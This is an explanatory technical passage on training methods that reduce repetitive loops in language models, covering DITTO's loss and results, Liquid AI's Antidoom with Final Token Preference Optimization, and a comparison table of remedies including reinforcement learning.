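Xu and colleagues, who measured self-reinforcement in 2022, found that unlikelihood training left it in place. When they fed repeated sentences to models trained this way, the probability of another copy still rose with each repetition. Their own method, DITTO, trains directly on such sentences. It repeats a sentence until it fills the model's input, then compares each token's probability with that of the same token in the previous copy:

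$$L_{n,l} = -\log\Big(1-\big|\,p(x_{n,l}) - \lambda\,p^{*}(x_{n-1,l})\,\big|\Big)$$

Here $x_{n,l}$ is token $l$ of copy $n$, and the asterisk means that training treats the earlier probability as fixed. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a token that had probability 0.6 in the previous copy should have probability 0.3 in the next. If the model gives it 0.8 instead, the loss is 0.69. Half of the updates use ordinary text, so the model can still learn when repeating a name or phrase is useful.

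After this training, the probability of another copy fell quickly as copies accumulated. The table shows greedy output on Wikipedia text. MAUVE measures how closely the generated text resembles human writing, and the best score is 1.

| Training | Duplicated 4-grams | Duplicated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, human text only | 28.3% | 7.4% | 27.0 | 0.57 |
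| Unlikelihood, both stages | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.3 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

Two-stage unlikelihood training removed the most repetition, but Xu and colleagues found that the resulting text often had little to do with the opening. Human judges preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons between the two methods. DITTO also improved the model's predictions of real text, while both kinds of unlikelihood training made them slightly worse.

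Training with DITTO teaches a language model much the same thing as training on Pipis and colleagues' graph walks that favoured untried paths. But each DITTO training example repeats a single sentence word for word, and the method was tested on models that continue articles or summarise news. These tests don't show whether DITTO would help a reasoning model that keeps restarting an argument in different words.

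### Antidoom and the first token of a loop

A more recent method was designed for reasoning models. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) describes Antidoom, which tries to change the model only at the points where loops begin. It works as follows:

1. The model answers mathematics and coding prompts that tend to provoke loops, at a low temperature.
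2. A program looks for passages that repeat at least four times and cover at least 60 characters.
3. In each loop, it finds the first token of the first repeat. If a model writes "17 times 6 is 102. Let me double-check." over and over, this is the second "17" in the text, since the first copy may be sound reasoning.
4. At that position, it collects the model's other likely tokens, removes very short or non-alphanumeric ones, and keeps up to 20. These are the chosen tokens, and the one that began the loop is the rejected token.
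5. It balances the examples so that a few common words do not dominate, because suppressing words such as "Wait" too strongly harms reasoning.
6. Training then raises the chosen tokens relative to the rejected one, at that position only.

The training step, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), adapts Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model to prefer one response over another. FTPO compares single tokens instead of whole responses, and it spreads the preference over several alternatives so that no single replacement becomes overused. It also penalises changes in the scores of all other tokens more heavily than changes in the scores of the chosen and rejected ones. The penalty applies to raw scores rather than to probabilities because, under the softmax, lowering one token's probability raises the others.

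The share of responses that looped fell from 10.2% to 1.4% for an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% for Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Test scores rose for both models. For the LFM model, collecting about 20,000 examples took around an hour on eight GPUs, and training took one or two hours on one GPU.

Liquid AI stops training when the chosen tokens beat the rejected one in 35% of the examples, because longer training tended to make the model worse and often created new loops. Even when training stops at the right time, the model can take different paths, where other tokens start new loops. Repeating the procedure on those loops reduced looping further.

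Before the training, the LFM model scored better at higher temperatures, where it looped less. Afterwards, both models did best with nearly greedy decoding, and their scores fell as the temperature approached 1. This suggests that high temperatures had helped these models mainly by preventing loops. Raising the temperature wasn't a complete remedy even before training, since Liquid AI still saw significant looping at a temperature of 0.67.

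Liquid AI sells the LFM models and developed the method, so it has an interest in good results. The published code and the second test, on another company's model, make the claims easier to check. Liquid AI attributes the higher scores entirely to reduced looping, which is plausible because the training contains no new solutions. Comparing scores on problems where the model did not loop before the training would test this directly.

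Liquid AI's explanation of how loops start is less certain. It blames words that the model has learned to overuse, but the most common loop-starting token was "the", at 11.4%, followed by "So" at 4.5%. "The" is one of the most common words in English, so it would probably top the list even if the model didn't overuse it.

Antidoom also doesn't check whether any of the alternatives leads to a correct answer. They come from the same model that got stuck, so if it can't identify the right next step, many of them will be wrong. Like a higher temperature, the method gets the model out of the loop without teaching it what to do next, but it doesn't add randomness everywhere else.

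### Comparison with reinforcement learning

The remedies differ in what a developer has to supply and in the failures they leave behind.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it changes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding penalties | access to generation settings | token scores in the current response | semantic loops, established verbatim loops |
| LoopGuard | control of the KV cache | the context available to the model after a loop starts | semantic loops, over-generation |
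| Unlikelihood training and DITTO | the weights and ordinary text | the probability of repeated text | semantic loops, over-generation |
| Antidoom | the weights and prompts that cause loops | token preferences where loops begin | semantic loops, over-generation, the correct next step |
| Reinforcement learning | the weights, a way to score responses and many rollouts | the probability of whole responses or marked tokens | loops that are rare in sampled rollouts, prompts on which every rollout gets the same reward |

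Antidoom works well in two situations where reinforcement learning is weak. When every rollout for a prompt loops and earns the same reward, each loop could still provide a training example for Antidoom. Antidoom also collects its examples at low temperature, so it finds loops that random sampling would rarely produce.

An advantage of reinforcement learning is that it can reward the steps that lead out of a loop to the right answer. It can also discourage semantic loops without detecting them, because a response that keeps repeating the same idea usually earns no reward for its answer.

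The approaches differ most clearly on over-generation. The extra text may not repeat any phrase, in which case LoopGuard, DITTO and Antidoom have no repetition to correct. Reinforcement learning can penalize a missing stop token or text after the answer, though rewarding only the answer may not be enough. Outside reinforcement learning, the most direct remedy is ordinary instruction tuning on complete answers, as long as the training includes the stop token at the end of each one.

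A developer could also combine these methods, for example by using Antidoom before reinforcement learning so that fewer rollouts run to the limit. None of these studies tested that combination or compared Antidoom with reinforcement learning on the same model.
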